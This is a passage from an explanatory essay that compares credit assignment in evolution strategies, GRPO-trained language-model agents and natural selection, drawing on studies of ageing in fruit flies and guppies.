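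In the running example, if the program updates every 50 steps, variants that pay score −1 in the first window and the others score 0. In the second window, all variants start from the same state, so either all of them receive the 3 units or none do. The 3 units therefore give no information about whether to pay, and the program learns to keep the 1 unit.

The repair, called persistent evolution strategies, lets each variant continue from its own state. In every window the variant gets a new random change, and the program keeps a running sum of all the changes that this variant has had so far. It then multiplies the score for each window by the running sum:

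pull from window *t* = (1/σ) · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₜ) · Fₜ

A variant that receives the 3 units in the second window must have paid in the first, so its ε₁ was positive. Because ε₁ is still in the sum, the 3 units now pull θ upwards. The table shows the average pull on the single parameter from the earlier example.

| Method | First 50 steps | Second 50 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated evolution strategy | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
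| Persistent evolution strategy | −0.40 | +1.20 | +0.80 |
| One score for the whole episode | | | +0.80 |

Vicol and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated swimming robot. The truncated version failed, while the persistent version did as well as an evolution strategy that scored full episodes and needed slightly less experience. They also used both versions to choose a learning-rate schedule for a small image classifier, where an "episode" was a training run of 5,000 steps. With windows of 10 or 100 steps, the truncated version settled on a poor schedule, while the persistent version found a good one.

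The repair can add noise, because every old random change stays in the sum. When Vicol and colleagues divided a text of 10,000 characters into more and more windows, the variance of the estimate fell at first and then grew in proportion to the number of windows. The running sum also becomes slightly out of date whenever the program updates θ during an episode, so the learning rate must be fairly small. *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (2023) proposes keeping the same random change for a variant's entire episode, which makes the running sum unnecessary.

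### A language model trained without backpropagation

For large networks, the main obstacle has been the amount of computation needed to run many different variants. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduces it with a method called EGGROLL. A layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights normally needs a million random numbers per variant. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 1,000 numbers and multiply every number in one list by every number in the other to get a change for each weight. The variants can then share most of their computation, which makes training with large populations of billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster. Adding up the changes from many variants gives an update that is much less restricted in form than each individual change.

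Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model from scratch. The model predicts text one character at a time, and all its weights are 8-bit integers, which makes ordinary gradient training awkward. With a population of 1,048,576 variants, it reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte (lower is better). A population of two did far worse with the same text. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation with the same amount of text per update, reached 3.58. The evolved model needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The models also differ in design, so the comparison can't show which training method is better, but it shows that pretraining without backpropagation is possible.

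However, the program updated the weights after every 100 characters, carrying the network's memory over to the next 100. As in truncated backpropagation through time, a change to the weights got no credit for improving predictions beyond those 100 characters. Replacing backpropagation with an evolution strategy therefore didn't assign credit over a longer span of text.

Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, an evolution strategy's average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided σ shrinks fast enough. With small random changes, an evolution strategy therefore follows the gradient noisily and is about as greedy as gradient descent.

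Shortly before EGGROLL appeared, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to fine-tune all of the billions of parameters in large language models. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) continues the work on restricted random changes. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) links evolution strategies to models losing skills they had already learned.

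### How these methods differ from natural selection

In all these experiments, a designer chose the score and decided when an episode began and ended. Such and colleagues could replace "get close to the goal" with "go somewhere new" and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. In nature, nobody chooses what counts as fitness, and an organism's fitness depends partly on its competitors, predators and mates, which also evolve. The networks in these experiments mostly played alone, in a world that stayed the same from one generation to the next.

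Reproduction also happens outside the episode. The program copies the network after the final score, and copying requires nothing from the agent, so it doesn't matter when the agent earned its points. A bird, by contrast, has to feed its chicks while keeping itself alive, and it can die before it breeds.

An evolution strategy resembles natural selection less than a genetic algorithm does. The program uses the scores of all the variants, including the worst, to compute one new set of parameters, then discards the variants, so none of them has descendants. A genetic algorithm does have parents and offspring, but its designer can keep the best network from one generation to the next and test it on 30 more games to check that its score wasn't luck. An animal can't be retested this way, although a gene carried by thousands of animals is tested in thousands of lives.

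## Language-model agents trained on one final score

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many turns. In each turn it writes some text, usually ending in an action such as a web search or a command, and then reads the result. Many of these agents are trained with gradients, but each attempt gets only one score at the end, as in evolutionary methods, and every step in the attempt gets the same credit.

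### The same credit for every token

The standard example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight. A program scores each attempt when it ends, for instance with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and compares the score *R* with the rest of the group:

credit = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The policy gradient then uses the same credit to raise or lower the probability of every token the model wrote in that attempt.

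If four of eight attempts succeed, μ and σ are both 0.5, so each token in a successful attempt gets a credit of +1 and each token in a failed one gets −1. If only one attempt succeeds, each of its tokens gets +2.65 and each token in the others gets −0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the group. Since every token in an attempt gets the same credit, a successful attempt that includes ten pointless searches makes all ten more likely. When an attempt goes well until its last command and then fails, the update discourages the good steps as much as the bad one.

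GRPO has no critic, the learned value estimate that actor-critic methods use to judge individual steps. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a critic as large as the language model takes up a lot of memory and can make training unstable. In the results they list for ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GRPO succeeded more often than PPO with a critic when the model had 1.5 billion parameters (73% against 54%), but slightly less often when it had 7 billion (78% against 80%).

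Like an evolution strategy, GRPO is unaffected by delay within an attempt, but it is just as susceptible to noise. In the running example with a hundred coin tosses, giving up the 1 unit raises an attempt's credit by only 0.2 on average. The model therefore needs about 50 groups of eight attempts before the difference begins to be distinguishable from the noise.

The environment gives one score per attempt, much as an organism's life produces one count of surviving offspring. GRPO can make more use of that score than selection can, because the training program records every token the model chose and backpropagation calculates how each weight affected the probability of those tokens. An evolution strategy uses only the random changes to the weights and the final score.

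### How averaging finds the steps that matter

Suppose a task takes 50 turns, and in each turn the agent chooses between A and B with equal probability. Only the choice in turn 3 matters, where A leads to success 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. About half the attempts succeed, so each attempt's credit is close to +1 or −1. Attempts with A in turn 3 average a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and attempts with B average −0.5. In every other turn, A and B both average zero.

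One group of eight attempts is far too small to show this. If four of the eight succeed, about a third of the irrelevant turns will by chance show a gap between A and B at least as large as the true gap of 1 in turn 3. With 64 attempts, the standard error of each gap falls to 0.25, and chance gaps of that size almost never occur.

Longer attempts make learning harder. The variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of turns, as with REINFORCE, so a 500-turn version of the task would need about ten times as many attempts. A long task may also require several correct choices. If success took ten correct choices between A and B, only one attempt in 1,024 would succeed at first, and more than 99% of groups would contain no successes.

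Real attempts are already long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Length of one attempt |
|---|---|
| Easy mathematics problem | about 500 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition | about 23,000 tokens |
| Repairing software in one test setup | about 64 turns, 131,000 tokens |
| Agent tasks in general | 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more |

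Uniform credit works reasonably well for shorter attempts. But in a failed attempt of 64 turns, a wrong command in turn 3 gets the same blame as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

### What it means for a step to deserve credit

The same survey covers 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that divide credit more finely. Some train a second model to grade each step. Others restart the agent partway through an attempt and compare how the new attempts end, or compare attempts that passed through the same situation. A few use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among contributors by how much each one adds on average. Hindsight methods estimate how likely a step is once the outcome is known.

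These methods don't all measure the same thing. In the survey's strictest definition, a researcher makes copies of the exact situation before a step, has the agent take that step in some copies and an alternative in others, and continues all the copies under the same rules. The step's credit is the difference between the two groups' average final scores. This estimate is unbiased, but it requires restoring the earlier situation, which a programmer can do with a simulated kitchen but usually not with a live website.

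Without restarts, even unlimited data may not show which action is better. Suppose a website has two equally common versions, and the agent clicks the left button on one and the right button on the other. It succeeds every time, but the log records only the clicks and the successes, not the version. The left button might work on both versions and the right button on only one, or the reverse. The log would be the same either way, so no method that uses only the log can tell which button is better. The survey uses a case with this structure to prove that missing information can make it impossible to tell even whether a step helped or harmed.

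### Judging a step by its outcome

Tan and colleagues start from a ratio that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019:

ratio = probability of the action, given that the attempt succeeded / probability of the action

If the agent opens the fridge in 20% of all attempts but in 40% of successful ones, the ratio is 2, so the action gets double credit. By Bayes's rule, success is twice as likely after opening the fridge as before the choice.

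To estimate the first probability, Tan and colleagues add the successful outcome to the language model's prompt and calculate the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. They divide this by its average over all the actions in the same attempt, instead of calculating the second probability directly, and add the result to GRPO's uniform credit. They also prevent this extra term from reducing the credit for any action in a successful attempt. The additional calculations take about 8% of the training time.

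The shortcut is questionable because it partly rewards actions for being predictable. If an action is so obvious that the model would almost always take it, knowing the outcome changes nothing and the true ratio is 1. But the action is still more probable than the average action in the attempt, so the estimated ratio is above 1.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, it still raised success on ALFWorld from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%, and on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 66.1% to 73.8%. ALFWorld success rose further, to 96.9%, when Tan and colleagues also spread the credit over neighbouring steps, so assigning credit as sharply as possible didn't give the best result.

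*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ratio without querying the model. If an action always has the same effect in the same situation, the ratio equals the probability of success after the action divided by the probability of success before it. These probabilities are values in the sense of the Bellman equation, so hindsight credit amounts to comparing value estimates from before and after an action, much as an actor-critic method does.

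GraphHCA estimates these values from the group itself. It merges identical situations from different attempts and sets each one's value to the average value of the situations that followed it, multiplied by 0.95 to favour shorter routes. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of the value. GraphHCA rescales this credit across all the actions taken from the same situation and adds it to the uniform credit.

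Suppose an agent reaches the same kitchen in eight attempts. It opens the fridge in four of them, and three of those succeed. It opens a drawer in the other four, and one succeeds. The rescaled step credit is +1 for opening the fridge and −1 for opening the drawer.

| Choice and result | Attempts | Uniform credit for the choice | Uniform plus step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge, success | 3 | +1 | +2 |
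| Fridge, failure | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Drawer, success | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Drawer, failure | 3 | −1 | −2 |

The failed attempt no longer makes the agent less likely to open the fridge. The average credit for opening it rises from +0.5 to +1.5, and the spread around that average stays the same.

The rescaling can also magnify differences caused by luck. When two actions are equally common, it stretches any gap between them to +1 and −1, even if the true gap is tiny. If only one attempt reaches a situation, there is nothing to compare it with, so the step credit is zero. GraphHCA therefore depends on different attempts reaching the same situations, which should happen more often in a small simulated house than on the open web.

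On ALFWorld, GraphHCA raised success from 71.1% to 95.7% with the smaller model and from 73.4% to 96.9% with the larger one. It added less than 0.1% to training time and matched GRPO's final success rate in about a third of the steps. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that an agent can easily make unsolvable, success rose from 71.1% to 84.0%.

### How much finer credit gained

These gains depend heavily on the baseline. On WebShop, with the 7-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues report a 75.4% success rate for plain GRPO, which is higher than the 73.8% Tan and colleagues report for hindsight credit. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO figures from an earlier paper instead of training their own GRPO agents.

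*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it compares several versions trained under the same conditions. Each version mixed uniform credit with step credit, which came from comparing attempts that had reached the same observation. The adaptive version gave more weight to step credit when the agent's response was unusually surprising by the model's own probabilities. The table shows the results on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

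| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform credit only | 85.9% |
| Step credit only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mix (half and half) | 93.1% |
| Mix adapted to each step | 96.9% |
| Adapted weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

Step credit alone did slightly worse than uniform credit, but combining the two worked much better than either alone. Step credit is noisy because it compares only a few attempts at each step, while uniform credit is reliable but gives every step the same score.

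The adapted weights probably help because surprising responses tend to occur where the agent might have taken a different action. When the researchers had the trained agent respond repeatedly in the same situations, two responses led to different actions 18% of the time where the original response had been more surprising, and 10% of the time where it had been less surprising.

In the matched comparison, finer credit raised the score by 11 points. The gain would be 24 points against the GRPO score of 72.8% that the researchers quote from earlier work, so more than half of that apparent advantage comes from other differences, such as longer training. The 11 points are also somewhat uncertain, because the main result comes from the best-scoring checkpoint of a single training run.

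ALFWorld attempts last at most 50 steps, and success rates are close to the maximum. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer questions that require several pieces of evidence. When the agent's context fills up, it writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. Cited turns get extra credit in successful attempts. The training program then compares attempts at the same question. It increases the credit for turns cited only in successful attempts, increases the blame for turns cited only in failed attempts, and removes the extra credit from turns cited in both.

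Self-Credit answered 47.0% of the questions correctly with a 32-billion-parameter model and 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. A method that also wrote summaries but used uniform credit reached 36.9% and 32.1%. The test had only 83 questions, so these gaps amount to seven or eight questions. Crediting random turns instead of the ones the agent cited lowered Self-Credit's scores to 38.6% and 32.5%, so the citations contained useful information.

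Assigning credit more finely can also hurt performance. GiGPO, a 2025 method that compares actions taken in matching situations, did better than GRPO on ALFWorld in all of these papers. But on GAIA, a test of web research, Yin and colleagues found that GiGPO scored 13.3% and GRPO scored 34.3%.

### Evolution strategies against GRPO

An evolution strategy gives no credit to individual tokens. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes it more tolerant of long delays than reinforcement learning, citing a theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues (2019). In that analysis, the difficulty grows with the fourth power of the delay before the reward for methods that randomise actions, and with the square of the number of parameters for methods that randomise parameters.

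Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 variants per update to train a model with billions of parameters using an evolution strategy. The second half of the result above implies that this should be hopeless. If the analysis far overestimates the difficulty of training many parameters in this setting, it may also overestimate the difficulty caused by delay.

Their main experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy beat both PPO and GRPO on all seven models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The evolution strategy used the same settings throughout, while the researchers tuned the settings for each reinforcement-learning run.

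*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, a replication from January 2026, used Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. It trained two of the models they had used, on 200 examples per task. The table compares the accuracies on Countdown, using the better of the two GRPO group sizes that Qiu and colleagues tried.

| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Replication |
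|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategy | 37.3% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategy | 16.8% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5% | 37.6% |

The two papers' results differ mostly for GRPO, whose accuracy differs by 42 points for one model and 23 for the other. These differences are larger than the gap between the two methods in either paper. The implementation, settings or evaluation must therefore strongly affect accuracy, and neither set of results can establish which method is better in general.

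The replication also tested both methods on three sets of mathematics problems. Their scores were within about four points of each other, and GRPO was ahead in five of the six comparisons. The paper describes the evolution strategy as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO overall, but this omits the 22-point gap for Llama on Countdown.

Neither the Countdown experiment nor the replication varied the delay. In both, the model writes one answer and receives a score for it. A direct test would keep the puzzle the same and add more and more irrelevant turns before the score. The nearest evidence is the comparison in *Agentic ESOpt*, where an evolution strategy did best only on tasks of at least 15 turns, but longer tasks also differ from shorter ones in ways other than delay.

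The replication did find a clear difference in what the models forgot. As the evolution strategy trained Qwen on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by roughly 10% from its best level. It kept falling after progress on Countdown had practically stopped, at about 200 updates. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* links the forgetting to the size of the weight changes. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while the evolution strategy altered most of them. Random changes to weights that don't affect the puzzle still enter the evolution strategy's update, and they average out only if there are enough variants. This weakness therefore concerns which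 weights get credit, and has little to do with assigning credit over time. The evidence comes from only one model and one test of older skills, and a population of more than 30 variants might reduce the problem.

### Long tasks and long plans

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a "time horizon" for each model. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By those figures, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

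*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the trend as a measurement rather than a law, since researchers dispute whether the figures are comparable across generations of models and whether they carry over to messier work. It distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the amount of text a model can read at once and from its ability to remember between sessions. It also notes that the same model can complete longer tasks when better software manages its tools, memory and recovery from errors.

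None of these quantities measures how far ahead an agent plans. An agent could repair a large program, a job that would take a person 16 hours, by repeatedly running the tests and fixing the first error, without ever considering more than the next error. But an agent might also take one minute to choose a file format because it expects a problem that will arise hours later.

The number of turns an agent takes is not a reliable guide to its performance either. On WebShop, hindsight credit raised the success rate and shortened the average attempt from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, as the agent left out unnecessary steps. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 32-billion-parameter agent trained with Self-Credit answered more questions correctly than the GRPO agent by searching for longer, taking 39 turns on average compared with 13.

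GRPO's final score covers every consequence within the attempt, so training can favour a choice whose benefit comes a hundred turns later. It can also favour an agent that only reacts, if reacting is enough to finish the task. To measure how far ahead the agent plans, researchers could offer it the trade of 1 unit now for 3 later in tasks of equal length and vary when the 3 units arrive. The trade would have to be new to the agent, because an agent trained on it might accept it out of fixed habit, as a bird hides seeds whenever the days get shorter.

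## What natural selection counts within a lifetime: ageing in flies and guppies

Suppose every female in one strain of insect has two daughters at the age of one year and then dies, while every female in another strain does the same at two years. Females of both strains have the same number of daughters, but after ten years a founder of the early strain has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 living descendants and a founder of the late strain has 2⁵ = 32. If half of all daughters die before they can breed, each female leaves one breeding daughter on average, so both strains stay the same size and the timing makes no difference.

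Natural selection gives no credit to single acts, but the two strains show that a birth can count for more or less depending on when it comes. One count of offspring is therefore an incomplete score for a life, unlike the final result that a training program uses to score a language-model agent.

### How the timing of a birth changes its weight

Biologists calculate these weights with the Euler-Lotka equation:

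1 = Σₓ e⁻ʳˣ · l(x) · m(x)

Here l(x) is the probability that a newborn survives to age *x*, m(x) is the number of offspring it can expect to have at that age, and *r* is the growth rate that makes the sum equal 1. For the early strain the equation is 1 = 2e⁻ʳ, so the strain doubles every year. For the late strain it is 1 = 2e⁻²ʳ, so the strain grows by a factor of 1.41 a year. A mutation that raises *r* for its carriers tends to spread. There are exceptions, but in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007) consider a mutation's effect on *r* the best general guide to whether it will spread.

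In the running example, suppose an animal can give up 1 offspring now to have 3 more a hundred steps later. If 1% of animals die at each step, it has a 37% chance of living long enough, so it can expect 3 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1.10 later offspring, slightly more than the 1 it gives up. If the population also grows by 1% per step, an offspring born now will on average have 1.01¹⁰⁰ = 2.7 descendants by the time the other 3 are born. The delayed gain is then worth only 1.10 / 2.7 = 0.41 offspring now, so selection favours animals that have the 1 offspring now.

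| Deaths per step | Population growth per step | Weight kept per step of delay | Value of 3 offspring after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1% | none | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| 1% | +1% | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 1% | −1% | 1 | 3.00 |

The arithmetic is the same as for a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.98, but OpenAI's engineers chose γ, whereas the weights in the table follow from how many animals die and how fast the population grows. These weights can change when the animals' behaviour changes. Rose and his co-authors suggest that this may have happened in human evolution. Intelligence and tools may have prevented many early deaths, which would have given later births more weight and so favoured still longer lives.

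Deaths lower the value of later offspring by making them less likely to be born. An agent that doesn't discount, in a game with a 1% chance of ending at each step, would also value the delayed gain at 1.10, because that is what it would receive on average. Only population growth makes a later offspring count for less even if it is certain to be born. In a shrinking population, later births count for more.

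No population can grow by 1% per step for long. In a population of stable size, *r* is zero, so the weight e⁻ʳˣ drops out of the equation. Avila and Lehmann's *Life history evolution and uninvadable mortality schedules* models this case. In the model, a single mutant's descendants are certain to die out if the mutant's expected lifetime number of offspring, accounting for deaths, is 1 or less. Selection in a stable population therefore comes close to scoring whole lifetimes without discounting later offspring.

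### Why selection weakens with age

The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher introduced reproductive value in 1930. For an animal of age *x*, it is the expected number of offspring from that age onwards, adjusted for population growth:

v(x) = [eʳˣ / l(x)] · Σ e⁻ʳʸ · l(y) · m(y), summed over all ages *y* from *x* onwards

Dividing by l(x) takes into account that the animal has already survived to age *x*. Fisher noticed that reproductive value and the chance of surviving another year both fall as adults get older, and hinted at a connection. Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, turned such hints into a formula. He asked how much *r* changes if a mutation slightly alters survival at one particular age. The answer is s(x)/T, where *T* is a measure of the length of a generation and

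s(x) = Σ e⁻ʳʸ · l(y) · m(y), summed over all ages *y* after *x*

This sum isn't divided by l(x), which changes the result. Suppose an animal has a 50% chance of surviving each year and dies after breeding at age three. The population is stable, so *r* is zero.

| Age | Chance of reaching it | Births at that age | Reproductive value | Hamilton's weight on surviving the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
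| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A three-year-old can expect four times as many offspring as a newborn, but only one newborn in eight lives to be three. A mutation that reduces the chance of surviving the first year by 1% of its value lowers expected lifetime births by 1%. The same reduction in survival between ages two and three lowers them by only 0.5%. Hamilton used life histories like this one, in which Fisher's reproductive value keeps rising, to argue that reproductive value can't explain ageing. Hamilton's own weight stays at 1 until the first births, because an animal that dies before then leaves no offspring, and then declines to zero at the last birth.

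The weight falls even in an animal that doesn't age. If 1% die at every step and the survivors breed equally well at every age, the weight on survival at step 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its initial value. A mutation that kills its carriers at step 300 has little effect on how many descendants they leave, because most carriers would have died before then. In humans, Huntington's disease usually appears in middle age, when most carriers have already had their children, so selection acts only weakly against the mutation that causes it.

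Ageing can evolve in two ways. Harmful mutations that act late in life can build up because selection is too weak to remove them. A gene can also spread because it helps early in life, even though it does harm later. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, natural selection, and the evolution of senescence*, pointed out that whether such a gene spreads depends on when its effects occur as well as how large they are.

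In the imaginary animal, births at age one have a weight of 0.5 and births at age three have a weight of 0.125. A gene that adds 0.2 births at age one and removes 0.5 births at age three changes the weighted total by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.125 × 0.5 = +0.0375, so it spreads. This looks like the choice of an agent with a heavy discount, but the credit is assigned correctly, because the added early births leave more descendants on average than the lost later ones would have.

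Hamilton concluded that selection must put less weight on survival as any conceivable organism gets older, and that ageing is therefore an inevitable outcome of evolution. Baudisch disputes this in *Hamilton's indicators of the force of selection* (2005). Hamilton's formula applies to mutations that lower survival by the same proportion at any age. A mutation that instead raises the existing death rate by a tenth does more damage at ages when the death rate is already high, so selection against it can become stronger with age.

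Avila and Lehmann likewise find that selection doesn't have to favour mortality that rises with age. Rose and his co-authors reply to a related challenge that its examples are organisms that reproduce by cloning, and they think Hamilton's theory doesn't apply to those. This reply doesn't answer Baudisch's point, which is about how mutations act. Hamilton's result seems secure for one kind of mutation, but less secure as a proof that everything must age.

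### Fruit flies bred from old mothers

Fly breeders can test the theory directly, because they decide which eggs start the next generation. If a breeder collects eggs only on day 14, a fly's survival after that day has no effect on how many descendants it leaves. If the breeder instead waits until day 50, a female that has died or stopped laying by then leaves no descendants, however many eggs she laid when young. Hamilton's weight on survival then stays at 1 until day 50, so mutations that harm a fly at day 40 should disappear and ageing should start later.

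Earlier experiments of this kind had given inconsistent results. Rose (1984), in *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster*, therefore repeated the test in several populations of fruit flies, breeding each generation from older females. Ageing came later in all of the populations. A fruit fly lives about eight weeks in the laboratory, and according to Paaby and Schmidt (2009), its lifespan responds strongly to artificial selection. By 2007, Rose and his co-authors had reported that experimenters could speed up ageing as well as slow it down.

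Rose did to the flies roughly what OpenAI did to its Dota agent when it lengthened the agent's horizon. In both cases, later results began to count for more, while the process of improvement otherwise stayed much the same. But OpenAI's agent learned to make different decisions, whereas the selected flies may simply have had longer-lasting bodies, so a fly's survival to day 50 is not evidence that it can anticipate day 50.

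Linnen, Tatar and Promislow (2001), in *Cultural artifacts*, suggest that selecting for long life may only restore the lifespan that flies lost in captivity. When a laboratory keeps animals in separate generations and discards the old ones, late-acting harmful mutations can build up and gradually lower life expectancy. The three researchers compared wild, laboratory-adapted and selected flies for this reason. If they are right, the experiments don't show that selection can extend a fly's life beyond what is normal in nature. The loss would still support the theory, since the flies would have deteriorated at ages that no longer affected how many offspring they left.

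In 1992, two research teams reported that death rates in very large populations of flies stop rising at late ages. This at first looked like evidence against Hamilton's theory, which some researchers took to imply that death rates must keep rising. To explain the levelling-off, they proposed that frail flies die first and leave a tougher group behind. However, death rates also levelled off in highly inbred flies, which are genetically almost identical.

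Rose and his co-authors think the theory predicts that death rates level off late in life. Once the weight on survival is close to zero, chance has more influence than selection on which mutations spread, so selection can't make the flies age faster at one late age than at another. In their simulations, death rates levelled off even without differences in toughness between individuals.

### Guppies from dangerous streams

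Researchers have used wild populations to test another prediction that biologists made in the 1950s. If predators kill many animals before they grow old, late births should count for less, and the population should evolve to age faster. In the running example, raising the death rate from 1% to 2% per step in a stable population reduces the value of the delayed gain from 1.10 to 0.40.

Guppies, small fish that live in the streams of Trinidad, seem well suited to testing the classical theory of ageing, because some streams contain many predators and others few. Reznick, Bryant and colleagues (2004) compared how fish from both kinds of stream aged in *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies*. The theory predicted that, when kept away from predators, guppies whose ancestors came from dangerous streams would die earlier than the others, but they didn't. In *Science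 News*, Milius quotes Reznick as saying that "the classical theory is incomplete".

The weights explain how this can happen. Suppose that 1% of animals die at each step and the population grows by 1%, so the delayed gain is worth 0.41. Predators then arrive and kill another 1% of animals of every age at each step. Each animal is now less likely to survive to have later offspring, but the population has also stopped growing, so those offspring are discounted less for being born late. The two changes cancel exactly, and the delayed gain is still worth 0.41. *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, a guide to the many models of this question, treats this as the "null model". It measures the same thing as the table above, which is how much an offspring's expected contribution to later generations falls if its birth is delayed.

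The null result can fail because crowding limits real populations. When predators thin out a population, the survivors have more food. If the extra food helps more newborns survive, the population can return to a stable size even though adults still die more often. Late births then count for less, which matches the classical prediction. If the extra food mainly keeps older animals alive, late births could count for more, and predators could cause slower ageing to evolve.

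The guppy results contradict a simple rule about predators more than they contradict Hamilton's theory. Rose changed which births counted, but a predator changes the death rate, which may not alter how much early births count relative to late ones. To predict how guppies should age, a biologist would need to know which fish benefit when a stream becomes less crowded.

### Life after the last birth

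Hamilton's weight falls to zero at the last birth, yet many women live for decades after their last child is born. If selection depends only on births, it should do nothing to preserve a body that can no longer reproduce.

The usual reply is that older people help younger relatives to survive and have children. Avila and Lehmann write that hunter-gatherer children consume more than they produce for nearly two decades, while older people keep providing food long after their last child. They credit Ronald Lee's 2003 model, among others, with showing how these transfers of food can reduce mortality late in life and favour menopause.

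Their own model compares two rules for an animal's energy. Under one, the animal must produce exactly as much as it uses at every age. Under the other, it can run a deficit when young if it produces a surplus later, so that its expected budget balances over its lifetime. When they apply the model to humans, allowing food transfers leads to a longer period of growth, a longer life and survival after the last birth. Staying alive at a given age is valuable in this model because of both future births and the food the animal will give to others.

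The model assumes that those who share food are genetically identical, as Avila and Lehmann make clear. Suppose a woman could give up 1 child now to help 3 additional grandchildren survive a hundred steps later. Among clones, the 3 grandchildren would be worth 1.10, as in the first calculation, so selection would favour the sacrifice. In humans, a grandchild carries on average half as many of her genes as a child does, so the 3 grandchildren are worth only 0.55 and selection would not favour it unless the help came within about 40 steps.

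Female guppies, like women, can survive for a while after they last give birth, but guppies don't care for their young. Survival past the last birth is therefore not enough to show that it evolved because grandmothers help. Some of it may be a by-product of selection for a body that lasts through the breeding years. The human evidence is more suggestive because grandmothers' help is easy to observe, but it is mostly correlational.

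Demski argued that a lifetime is not like an episode, because a count of offspring leaves out care for relatives. Suppose one bird raises six chicks, each with a 20% chance of breeding, and another raises four well-fed chicks, each with a 40% chance. The first bird has more offspring, but on average only 1.2 of them breed, compared with 1.6 of the second bird's.

### A recursion that only biologists calculate

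Reproductive value can account for such differences by giving a well-fed chick a higher value than a hungry one. Grafen (2006), in *A theory of Fisher's reproductive value*, worked out the mathematics for populations divided into classes, which can be sexes, body weights or places. A parent's value, multiplied by the growth of the population in one generation, equals the sum of that parent's shares of its offspring's values.

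For animals of different ages, Grafen suggests treating an animal that survives the year as if it had produced an offspring one year older than itself. With p(x) as the chance of surviving from age *x* to the next, and a newborn's value set at 1, this gives

v(x) = m(x) + [p(x) / eʳ] · v(x + 1)

In the example with four ages, a two-year-old has 1 offspring and a 50% chance of becoming a three-year-old, whose value is 4, so the two-year-old's value is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. This calculation has the same form as the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with births in place of the reward and survival divided by population growth in place of γ.

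Grafen proves that weighting the offspring in one generation by these values gives the same comparison as counting descendants many generations later. The weighted score for one generation therefore does not stop at the parent's death. The proof assumes that the pattern of reproduction stays the same from one generation to the next, and that animals affect only their own number of offspring. It covers a parent that raises heavier chicks, but not a grandmother who helps her daughter to have more children.

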